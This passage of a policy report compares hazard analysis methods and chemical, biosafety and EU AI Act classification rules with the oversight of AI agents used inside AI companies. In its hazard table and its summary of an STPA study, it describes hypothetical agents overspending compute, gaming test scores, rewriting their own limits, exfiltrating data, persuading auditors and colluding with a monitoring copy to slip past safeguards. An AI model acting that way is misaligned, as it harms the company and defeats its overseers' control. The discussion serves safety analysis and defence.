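Suppose that an AI company lets an agent submit training jobs to its computing cluster, the shared machines on which it trains models. The design intent is that the agent runs the experiments a researcher has approved, within a fixed compute budget and with access only to that project's data, and reports the results accurately. A team might begin with rows like these, which are invented and do not describe any company's actual system:

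| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More** compute used | The agent keeps restarting failed jobs, or runs extra ones to improve its results | Other work has to wait, or the company trains a more capable model than it planned for | A budget in the agent's instructions | Enforce the budget in the scheduler, the software that allocates the machines |
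| Other permissions **as well as** those intended | Staff give the agent a shared account, or forget to withdraw old access | An error or misuse affects other projects | Access logs | Give each project its own account, with an expiry date |
| An objective **other than** the intended one | The instructions are vague, or the agent can raise its test score without doing the task well | Misleading results influence the next model | The researcher reads the agent's summary | Rerun a sample of experiments independently |
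| Approval **after** the job starts | Reviewers are busy and the scheduler does not wait for them | The review comes too late to prevent harm | A written rule that jobs need approval | Make the scheduler hold each job until someone approves it |
| **Reverse** control | The agent can edit the code that sets its limits | The limits no longer restrict it | Code review | Keep that code where the agent cannot change it |

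BSI considers the guide word "reverse" normally irrelevant to programmable electronics. That is reasonable for the standard's example, a computer that brakes a speeding train, because the computer cannot rewrite the speed limits it receives from the track. An agent with permission to change the company's code might be able to rewrite the limits it is supposed to follow, so "reverse" is useful for analysing it.

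The Department's advice on computer HAZOP also applies well here. Daily use continually tests ordinary control systems, whereas a safety system may stand idle until an emergency, when its defects show. A spending limit that no job has ever reached may have undetected defects for the same reason. The Department also warns about common causes, such as a single faulty circuit card that disables several control and information channels. If the scheduler and the monitoring software both depend on one login service, its failure could disable both.

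Most of the hazards in this table would not arise if the company used the same model only to answer questions in a chat window. A much weaker model with the same permissions could still waste the whole budget by restarting failed jobs. Classifying the model by capability would not reveal either fact, but it would help the team judge how bad the consequences could be.

### Trials on machine learning and AI agents

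Several research groups have adapted HAZOP to robots and machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) treats each node as an operational function and also examines the flows of data and commands between nodes. Experts choose the attributes to combine with the guide words. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) pairs HAZOP with fault tree analysis, which diagrams how component faults lead to a system failure. Gates in the diagram show whether several faults must occur together (AND) or any one is enough (OR). The pairing is sensible because HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time.

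*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) describes practical problems with HAZOP. The results become questionable if the boundary of the study is too wide or unclear, and no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten nodes with five parameters each and seven guide words give 350 combinations, and an agent with a hundred tools, each treated as a node, would give 3,500.

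The trial closest to internal deployment used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observes that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on an agent that helps with research inside an AI company. It can use the web and can read and change the company's confidential code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario came from an earlier paper that sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

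STPA has four stages. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. (In STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, not a property of one thing in it.) Second, they draw a diagram of which people, teams and programs control which others, and what feedback each receives. Third, they ask of every command in the diagram whether harm could follow if it is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong length of time. These questions serve much the same purpose as guide words. Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command or unsafe omission might occur.

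Mylius's diagram included the researcher who uses the agent, a weaker AI model that the company trusts to monitor it, a second copy of the agent that also acts as a monitor, and a human auditor. He identified six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, but to keep the demonstration manageable he analyzed only how the company could lose intellectual property if the agent sent sensitive data outside it. He then developed scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

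In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft by the agent but delays shutting it down, because the company wants to finish important research and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether the command worked. The agent may also persuade the human auditor to approve suspicious work, or keep information between tasks in storage it is allowed to use. The delayed shutdown is the most instructive of these because it could happen even if all the equipment worked perfectly, and testing the model's abilities would not reveal that the security team can be overruled.

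Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. His demonstration supports this only weakly, because the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a second look was likely to add something, and nobody analysed the same scenario with another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He recommends a pilot in which one or two people study a single threat at a real company, compare their findings with the company's existing list, and record the cost. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Catching these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is better evidence that a company can carry out STPA with few staff than that STPA works on AI agents.

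Mylius argues that STPA fills gaps left by older methods, including HAZOP, and criticises traditional techniques for focusing on component failures. This criticism applies more to failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from a broken part, than to HAZOP, which starts from a deviation, whatever its cause. But BSI acknowledges that HAZOP examines parts individually, while serious hazards sometimes arise from interactions between several parts, and that teams frequently fail to follow a deviation's effects from one part to the next. For an agent surrounded by monitors and reviewers, a diagram of who controls what is probably a better starting point than a list of nodes.

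### Can a team study a general-purpose agent?

A pump's designers can specify how much it should deliver, but a company may want its agent to do whatever researchers ask, which gives a HAZOP team very little to define deviations against. BSI says that a study's value depends on a complete and accurate description of the design, and that HAZOP ignores anything the description leaves out. A model's weights are a complete description in one sense, but nobody can tell by inspecting them what the model will do.

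The best reply is to study the job instead of the model, because a team can state what an agent with access to the cluster should do there even if it cannot describe everything the model can do. STPA avoids the problem in another way, by turning each hazard into a constraint that makes sense even when the agent's task is open-ended, such as "The LLM agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities". With either approach, the company needs a new study whenever it gives the agent a substantially different job, and someone has to notice when researchers start using it for a job that no team has studied.

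A harder objection is that an agent, unlike a blocked pipe, may deviate deliberately and wait until an alarm is off to do so. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). But if an agent looks for actions that escape the first safeguard, and these also tend to escape the second, their combined miss rate could be close to one in a hundred, or worse if the agent learns which actions work.

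HAZOP can account for intent to some extent. BSI asks designers to identify foreseeable misuse, and engineers have adapted the method to cyberattacks on industrial plants. Mylius goes further by treating the agent as untrusted from the start and considering that its second copy, acting as a monitor, might collude with it. A HAZOP team can do the same by asking, for every safeguard, what would happen if the agent were trying to get past it. The team can record only the tricks it thinks of, so a company also needs people who attack the safeguards in practice, as the METR employee did at Anthropic, and should add their discoveries to the study.

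The most practical difficulty is that an AI system can change faster than a HAZOP can be completed. According to BSI, the best time for a HAZOP is just before the design is frozen, but in Kwon and Casper's hypothetical example, engineers adjust their internal system every day and never freeze it. A HAZOP that took forty half-day meetings would describe a system that no longer existed by the end, and a review every five years would be almost useless.

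Management of change partly answers this objection, because it requires a review of each change rather than a fresh study of the whole plant. BSI also recommends periodic reviews to catch "creeping change", the accumulation of modifications that each seemed too small to matter. However, the exemption for replacements in kind would need care. A new pump that meets the old specification will usually behave like the old one, but a retrained model can pass all the old tests and still behave differently in situations they did not cover. A cautious company would therefore treat every new set of weights as a change.

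Mylius suggests that language models could do some of the analysis, because a structured method divides it into small tasks that people can check. This would make frequent reviews much cheaper. BSI discourages companies from letting software entirely replace the study leader, though in 2001 it was referring to checklist programs. The more serious concern now is that a language model might overlook or conceal the same dangers as the agent under review, so people would have to check its work most carefully where the possible losses are greatest.

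Companies can also reduce the number of reviews by keeping the agent's surroundings stable. If the scheduler, permissions and shutdown procedure stay the same, a team can study them once, assuming the agent may behave badly, and many changes to the model will not affect the findings. The study remains valid only while the team's assumptions about the agent's abilities hold. Mylius proposes using such an analysis to decide where capability thresholds are necessary. For example, if a safeguard depends on the agent being unable to deceive a human auditor, the company should test each new version for that ability and repeat the study once the agent has it.

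## Genetically modified organisms: rules for use inside the laboratory

European law regulates genetically modified microbes as soon as someone starts making them, even if they will never leave the building. Seveso III can ignore small stocks of chlorine because a small leak does limited harm, but even a single vial of microbes can be dangerous because any that escape may multiply and cross borders. Stolen model weights are similar because a thief can copy them without limit. The laboratory rules are therefore a better guide than Seveso III's tonnage thresholds to when duties should begin for internal deployment.

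### Contained use and release

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, which means making, growing, storing, destroying or otherwise using them under specific measures that limit their contact with people and the environment. The term "micro-organism" includes viruses and cultured animal and plant cells.

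Directive 2001/18/EC governs deliberate release, both for sale and for any other purpose, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Open-air research trials have their own procedure under this law, and each release needs a separate environmental risk assessment, as the Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework* explains. A bacterium designed to break down spilt oil would come under Directive 2009/41 in a flask and Directive 2001/18 in a test plot, even if the researchers and their purpose were the same, because the distinction depends on whether the organism is contained, not whether it is sold. Once an organism is approved for the market, Directive 2009/41 no longer applies to it, provided that users follow any conditions of the approval.

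How an organism was made determines whether Directive 2009/41 covers it. Inserting foreign DNA counts as genetic modification, but the directive excludes organisms produced by mutagenesis, which causes mutations without inserting genes. It also leaves natural pathogens to other laws, however deadly they are. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, says in *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026) that this reliance on process is the core shortcoming of the EU's rules on genetic modification. It also complains that the rules for contained use treat some techniques differently from the rules for release.

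The association has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it is right that the technique used to make an organism is a poor guide to the harm the organism can do. This matters less than it seems for contained use, because the technique only determines who must carry out an assessment, and the assessment covers the organism's harmful properties. A laboratory also knows whether it has inserted a gene. Training compute likewise describes how a system was made, so it is a poor guide to the harm the system can do, but developers know how much they used.

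The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the rules for selling modified microbes by amending Directive 2001/18, but it would not amend Directive 2009/41. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

### From organism to class

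The user (the person or organisation responsible for the work) assigns each contained use to one of four classes. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 September 2000* (2000) gives guidance on how to do this.

The user first assesses the organism by considering the original microbe, the inserted gene, the source of that gene, and the vector (the piece of DNA that carries the gene in). Modification can make a microbe more harmful, less harmful or neither. The user judges how severe any harm would be, leaving its likelihood for later. For a pathogen, this means assuming that a susceptible person or animal has caught it. Existing lists of natural pathogens help the user assign an initial class.

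The user then considers exposure, assuming the containment measures that normally go with the initial class. Relevant facts include the volume and concentration of the culture, any procedure that throws droplets into the air, the disposal of waste, and whether the microbe could survive outside the laboratory. The user may then keep the initial class, lower it, or add containment measures and perhaps raise it. Finally, the user checks that the remaining risk is acceptably low under the chosen measures.

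The initial class therefore measures hazard, and the final class measures risk. When in doubt, the user must apply the stricter measures unless there is enough evidence for weaker ones and the national authority agrees.

The final class determines both the precautions and the paperwork:

| Class | Risk of the activity | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority the first time the premises are used for contained use; later class 1 work needs only a written assessment |
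| 2 | Low | Notify each use; start at once if the premises already have clearance for class 2 or higher, otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects |
| 3 | Moderate | Notify each use and wait for written consent, which the authority must give or refuse within 45 days if the premises already have clearance for this class or higher, otherwise within 90 |
| 4 | High | The same as for class 3 |

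The 45 or 90 days do not include time that the authority spends waiting for further information or consulting the public.

A class 1 laboratory needs little more than easily cleaned benches, suitable protective clothing, a steriliser on site and good working habits. Class 2 adds restricted access, a biohazard sign and treatment of waste to kill the organisms. A class 3 laboratory must be separate from other areas and sealable for fumigation. Normally its exhaust air is filtered and its air pressure is kept lower than that of its surroundings, so that air leaks inwards. Class 4 requires an airlock, a shower and a complete change of clothes on the way in and out.

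### A glowing bacterium

Suppose a university wants to insert a gene for a fluorescent protein into *Salmonella*, so that researchers can watch the bacterium invade cells under a microscope. Most strains cause food poisoning, which is usually treatable, and the EU's rules on protecting workers put them in the second of four groups. The protein makes the bacterium glow and has no known effect on disease. The vector needs more care, because it may carry an antibiotic resistance gene. If doctors use that antibiotic against *Salmonella*, or if the vector moves easily into other bacteria, the modified strain could be more harmful than the original. If neither is true, the initial class is 2.

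The researchers will grow a few millilitres at a time in closed tubes and sterilise the waste. Ordinary class 2 precautions are enough for this, so the final class is also 2. If the university's building has clearance only for class 1, the researchers must notify the authority and wait 45 days before starting. If it already has clearance for class 2, they can start as soon as they have notified the authority.

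Now suppose a company wants to grow thousands of litres of the same strain to make a vaccine, and to concentrate the culture in a centrifuge that can release a fine mist if a seal fails. The hazard is the same, but a leak would expose many more people to many more bacteria. The company may need extra containment, and it may have to move the work to class 3 if class 2 measures cannot control the mist. If its premises lack class 3 clearance, it might have to wait up to 90 days for consent. If the company used a weakened strain that can grow only on a nutrient supplied in the laboratory, the class might fall to 1.

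### Who checks the class?

Users classify their own work, which gives them a reason to choose a low class. Directive 2009/41 deals with this partly by letting the authority change the class, demand more information, and suspend or end the work. The authority must check that the assessment and class in each notification are correct, and member states must organise inspections. Users must also review the assessment periodically, and immediately if there is reason to think the class is wrong.

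These checks are weakest where an error would matter most, when a laboratory wrongly puts dangerous work in class 1. If the building already has clearance, the laboratory sends the authority no notification. The authority would then find out only from an inspection, a request for records, or an accident, which users must report immediately. If the laboratory wrongly puts the work in class 2, it does send a notification, and an official may notice the mistake.

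Under the directive, outsiders can learn more about notified work than they usually can about internal AI systems. A company can ask the authority to keep commercial details confidential, but it cannot keep secret its name and address, the organism's general characteristics, the location and class of the work, the containment measures, or the evaluation of foreseeable harm. If an organism's escape could seriously endanger people outside the laboratory, the authority must make sure before work starts that an emergency plan exists and that information about it is public.

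The directive gives research no general exemption, and much of it consists of rules for laboratories. Some research faces lighter rules because its risk is low. The directive can also exempt particular types of organism, but only after somebody has proved that each type is safe, and the list of exempt types in the 2009 text is empty.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists outside genetic engineering make the same distinction between an organism and the work done with it. A risk group classifies an organism by how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and whether treatment exists. A biosafety level describes the laboratory and working practices that an activity requires. The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. A Risk Group 3 pathogen does not always need a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, though people often assume it does because both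 scales run from 1 to 4.

HIV shows that an organism's risk group does not by itself determine the containment it needs. American guidelines place the virus in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at Biosafety Level 2. The virus does not spread through the air, and a blood sample contains far less of it than the concentrated stocks that some research and vaccine production require. Work with large volumes of concentrated virus calls for Biosafety Level 3. Infection is equally dangerous in both settings, but the chance of it occurring differs.

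Directive 2009/41 treats risk groups the same way. According to its annex on assessment, lists of natural pathogens give "only a provisional indication" of an activity's class. In the United States, an institution subject to the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, must currently get NIH's approval before lowering any project's containment below the level that usually matches the agent's risk group. A draft policy described by NIH (2026) would keep this requirement for the first request to lower containment for a given Risk Group 3 or 4 agent, and leave Risk Group 2 decisions to the institution's biosafety committee.

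### The United States: grants and lists

In the United States, whether biosafety rules bind a laboratory often depends on who funds it. The NIH Guidelines apply to organisations that receive NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the Guidelines cover all such research at these organisations, including projects without NIH money. A private company with no such support does not have to follow them, although in the EU it would have to notify regulators of the same work. A similar rule for AI would not cover most leading developers, because their money comes mainly from investors and customers.

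Within this limited group of institutions, the biosafety level affects how quickly an institution must report accidents to NIH. Institutions normally have 30 days to report a significant problem. But according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, they must immediately report a clear exposure at Level 2, and even a potential exposure at Levels 3 and 4.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, proposes a policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions as well as genetic engineering. Institutions would have to publish all their incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. But the new policy would still bind only institutions with NIH support. It was still under consideration in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules.

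The select agent rules apply to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. With some exceptions, holders must register with the federal government. Possession triggers the rules, as it does for chemicals under Seveso III. The rules exclude small amounts of the listed toxins but set no minimum amount for the listed microbes, which makes sense because only the microbes can multiply. As with the American chemical lists, a dangerous organism can fall outside these rules because nobody has listed it.

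### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

A list of existing pathogens is a poor way to control research that creates new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines "gain of function" as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. These mutations often occur naturally, and most are no cause for concern. A government that wants to restrict the dangerous ones has to specify which experiments the rules cover.

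U.S. federal policy on high-risk life sciences research changed twice within about fifteen months. A policy adopted in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order that month displaced it, and NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued on 20 July 2026 and leaves the select agent rules in force.

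The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment. The prohibition covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. If the outcome is only potential, an independent body must review the project before it can receive federal funding. The government describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

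Researchers must determine for themselves whether their proposals fall into either category and attest to their answer in writing. Their institutions certify the applications, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If an ongoing experiment may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

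Broad definitions can cover experiments that no list anticipated, but researchers may not know whether their own work is covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the ways of applying this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His comment appears in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, which quotes a news report from August.

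Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Research already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In mid-November, Harvard Medical School still listed this research as paused.

The prohibition does not cover purely private research. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require legislation. Purely computational research also remains allowed, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. This boundary is reasonable for laboratory work but would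 be useless for AI, where the computation itself can produce the hazard.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A biologist who inserts a gene into *Salmonella* can draw on more than a century of experience with the bacterium. The initial class relies heavily on this experience, because the user compares the modified organism with its parent. An AI developer can often guess that a slightly retrained model will resemble its predecessor. But a larger model, or one trained in a new way, may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Nobody can be sure of these before testing, so a provisional class for a training run would often be little more than a forecast.

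A developer could deal with this by applying the rule on doubtful cases and treating a new model as belonging to a high class until tests justified a lower one. Developers would object that most new models would then start under precautions they turn out not to need. That seems tolerable if testing takes days or weeks, but the tests would have to reliably show that a model lacks an ability, and a model may fail a test for an ability it has because the testers used it badly.

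Self-classification would also be riskier for AI than for genetically modified organisms. A university gains little by misclassifying one experiment, but an AI company may fall behind its competitors if it waits 90 days for consent. The authority would need staff able to challenge the company's assessment. It should also receive at least a short notice of work classified as low-risk, because otherwise it would face Kwon and Casper's circular problem.

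The waiting periods need not delay every change to an internal AI system. A company could not wait 45 days for each change to a system that changes daily, but Directive 2009/41 lets class 2 work start immediately after notification once the premises have clearance. An authority could likewise approve a company's computing cluster, with its access controls and monitoring, and then require only a notice for each new use within an agreed class. A change that could significantly affect the risk would require an updated notification, as the directive requires for microbes.

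Containment is harder to transfer to AI. A modified bacterium can make a vaccine just as productively inside a sealed steel tank. An AI agent that does research for its developer is useful largely because of its wide permissions, and each permission weakens its containment. The same model could therefore belong to different classes in different jobs, just as one pathogen can need different biosafety levels.

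## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their provider intends. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. Software that compares faces can therefore fall into three different classes while doing much the same thing in each. At a border gate, it may check a traveller against their passport photograph without being high-risk. If it also searches for the traveller's face in a criminal database, it is high-risk. If police run it on live video of a public square, the Act prohibits it, with a few exceptions.

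The border gate is one of many examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover AI systems, while general-purpose models have separate rules based on their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains.

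### Prohibited practices and dangerous products

The strictest class is prohibited practices. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service for companies, lists some kinds of manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. Some others, such as chatbots, must be identified as AI to the people dealing with them. The rest face almost no requirements. The Commission estimated when it prepared its proposal that they made up 85% of all systems.

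The Commission usually draws these classes as a pyramid with four levels. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola objects that the duty to tell people about AI is not a separate level, because it can also apply to high-risk systems. The pyramid also leaves out systems that do a listed job but qualify for an exception, although their providers must still do some paperwork.

Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a check by an outside body.

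A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or increase the bill. As in a HAZOP, the classification depends on the particular appliance.

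### The listed uses and their exceptions

The other way for a system to be high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies under Annex III only if it matches one of the specific uses listed, so operating in one of these areas is not enough.

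A program that compares CVs with vacancies is high-risk if it ranks applicants for an employer, but it is not on the list if it ranks vacancies for a job-seeker who alone sees the results. The European Commission justifies the recruitment entry by pointing out that hiring decisions affect people's access to a livelihood, and that employers have more power and information than applicants.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the use, so it does not take a system off the list. But Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that does not materially influence decisions and meets at least one of four conditions. These examples are based on the draft guidelines:

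| The system is meant to | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Scoring applicants' answers |
| Improve the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a manager's completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Doing so while evaluating the recruiters personally |
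| Prepare for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

No exception applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether an exception applies, writes down the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The register makes errors easier to find than in class 1 laboratory work, much of which needs no notification.

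### Intended purpose, own use and the dates

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes most of the evidence for its own classification. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. A customer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

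A system's intended purpose gives little information about what could happen if control of the system failed. Annex III has no equivalent of Seveso III's rule on what a runaway reaction could produce. A system whose intended purpose does not include a listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III, even if it would be very dangerous without its safeguards.

The duties begin when the provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. Under the Act, putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so a system that never leaves the company can be high-risk. A company that tests a recruitment tool on last year's applications is still developing the tool. It puts the tool into service when it starts using it on real applicants. The next section examines the Act's exemptions for scientific research and for work before a system is placed on the market or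 put into service.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the late guidelines helped speed up the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The company expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

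### Why lawmakers chose a list of uses

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when the best-known harms from AI came from particular uses, such as unfair screening of job applicants or mistaken identification by the police. The same techniques were harmless in many other programs. The Act's definition of AI is also very broad, and Gil Gasiola explains that the Commission argued it would be disproportionate to burden every system it covers, regardless of risk. The European Parliament and the member states later amended the proposal to add the chapter on general-purpose models.

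Critics object that lawmakers fixed the categories in advance instead of assessing the risk of each system. A harmless program may count as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exception. A health app that gives bad advice may escape the high-risk rules because it does not legally count as a medical device. Critics also say that the list rests on little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states then proposed further entries with little explanation.

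The best argument for a fixed list is that companies can find out in advance whether their systems are on it. Gil Gasiola notes that a company unsure of its class must either follow the stricter rules or risk a penalty. Assessing systems case by case would create this uncertainty for nearly everyone and leave more of the judgement to companies with an interest in the answer. The Act does allow some case-by-case assessment under Article 6(3), where a provider can show that its system does less harm than lawmakers assumed of the whole category.

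The lack of evidence is a weakness, but it is a better reason to revise the list often than to wait. Evidence of this kind of harm will always accumulate slowly, because rejected applicants seldom learn that software was responsible. The Commission has to review Annex III every year and can add uses without a full new law, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas, which do not include AI research. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation, which could take as long as the American attempts to list ammonium nitrate.

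### Two tools for one company

Suppose an AI company with an office in Dublin builds two tools for its own use there and sells neither. The first reads job applications, scores the applicants and proposes a shortlist. The second is a research agent that plans experiments, writes code and can launch training runs on the company's computing cluster.

The first tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the company puts the tool into service by using it. None of the exceptions applies, because scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. Once the rules apply, the company will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Before using the tool, the company must also assess whether it conforms to the Act and register it. The Act sets no threshold quantity,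 so a company that hires ten people a year has the same duties as one that hires ten thousand. But if the tool was in service before a cut-off date in the Act, the duties arise only when its design changes significantly.

The research agent is not a prohibited practice, and it is neither a product under Annex I nor a component of one. That leaves Annex III:

| Area | Does it cover the research agent? |
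|---|---|
| Biometrics | No, because the agent does not identify people or infer their emotions or sensitive characteristics |
| Critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not, although the agent works in a data centre |
| Education | No, because it does not admit, grade or monitor students |
| Employment | Only if it also manages or evaluates staff |
| Essential services | No, because it does not decide on benefits, credit, insurance or emergency calls |
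| Law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes | No |

The agent falls outside the entry for critical infrastructure, which seems the closest match because it includes data centres and cloud computing. The entry covers only safety components, which the European Commission interprets narrowly as AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could harm people or property. This includes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not one that predicts network load. The agent uses the machines but does not protect them. The entry also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, so even an AI system that stopped the agent from stealing the model's weights would not qualify.

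For household appliances, the Commission accepts that a part can be a safety component because of what happens when it fails. For critical infrastructure, its draft requires the component to perform one of several protective functions. Even if the agent could overload the cluster's cooling system and start a fire, it would fall outside the entry unless the company had also given it the job of preventing such accidents. The entry would then apply only if a member state had identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law, which might never happen for an AI company running a private cluster.

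The draft's definition of safety components for infrastructure also leaves out non-physical harm. Much of the harm researchers fear from internal agents, such as corrupted safety research, would not be physical, at least at first.

Employment is the one area that could easily cover the agent, whatever training runs it carries out. Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The agent is therefore high-risk if it gives the most important experiments to the researchers who answered its messages fastest last month, but not if it assigns them according to who is free. The entry protects human workers, so it does not cover an agent that manages only copies of itself.

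Under the high-risk rules, the company has extensive duties for the recruitment tool and none for the agent. The list works as lawmakers intended, since applicants need protection from unfair software and an agent running experiments makes no decisions about them. But a flawed recruitment tool can harm only the company's applicants, while an agent that spoils the training of the next model could affect everyone who later uses that model.

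### Agents with no single purpose

In practice, AI agents are seldom limited to one job. According to the European Commission's Service Desk, the AI Act has no separate category for them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. The Service Desk calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary and notes that people use the term "agent" for quite different things.

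Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that such systems are high-risk, and notes that many general-purpose products mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

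This could bring the Dublin company's agent under the Act by accident. If the company's documents describe the agent as an assistant for anything staff need, its intended purpose might include ranking job applicants. The company would then have to keep logs and arrange human oversight, which would also be useful for the agent's work on the computing cluster. But the company could avoid these duties by consistently forbidding staff to use the agent for recruitment and the other listed purposes. The agent would then lose only side jobs that look harmless, and would keep its access to the code and the training runs.

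A company cannot avoid the rules by dividing a listed job among several agents. The European Commission treats connected systems as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision on the list. If one agent extracted facts from CVs, another compared them with the vacancy and a third wrote a recommendation, the three together would still be high-risk. This rule resembles Seveso's summation of small stocks, but it adds up only contributions to a listed use. It does not capture a group of agents training a new model, whatever the group's size, because training a model is not a listed use.

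### Making a part before anyone knows the car

Car makers have faced a similar problem with parts that can go into many different vehicles. A chip maker may not know whether its processor will control the brakes or the seat heating. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, normally starts from a specific function in a vehicle. It rates each dangerous failure by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The result determines how rigorous the engineering must be, on a scale of four safety levels from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

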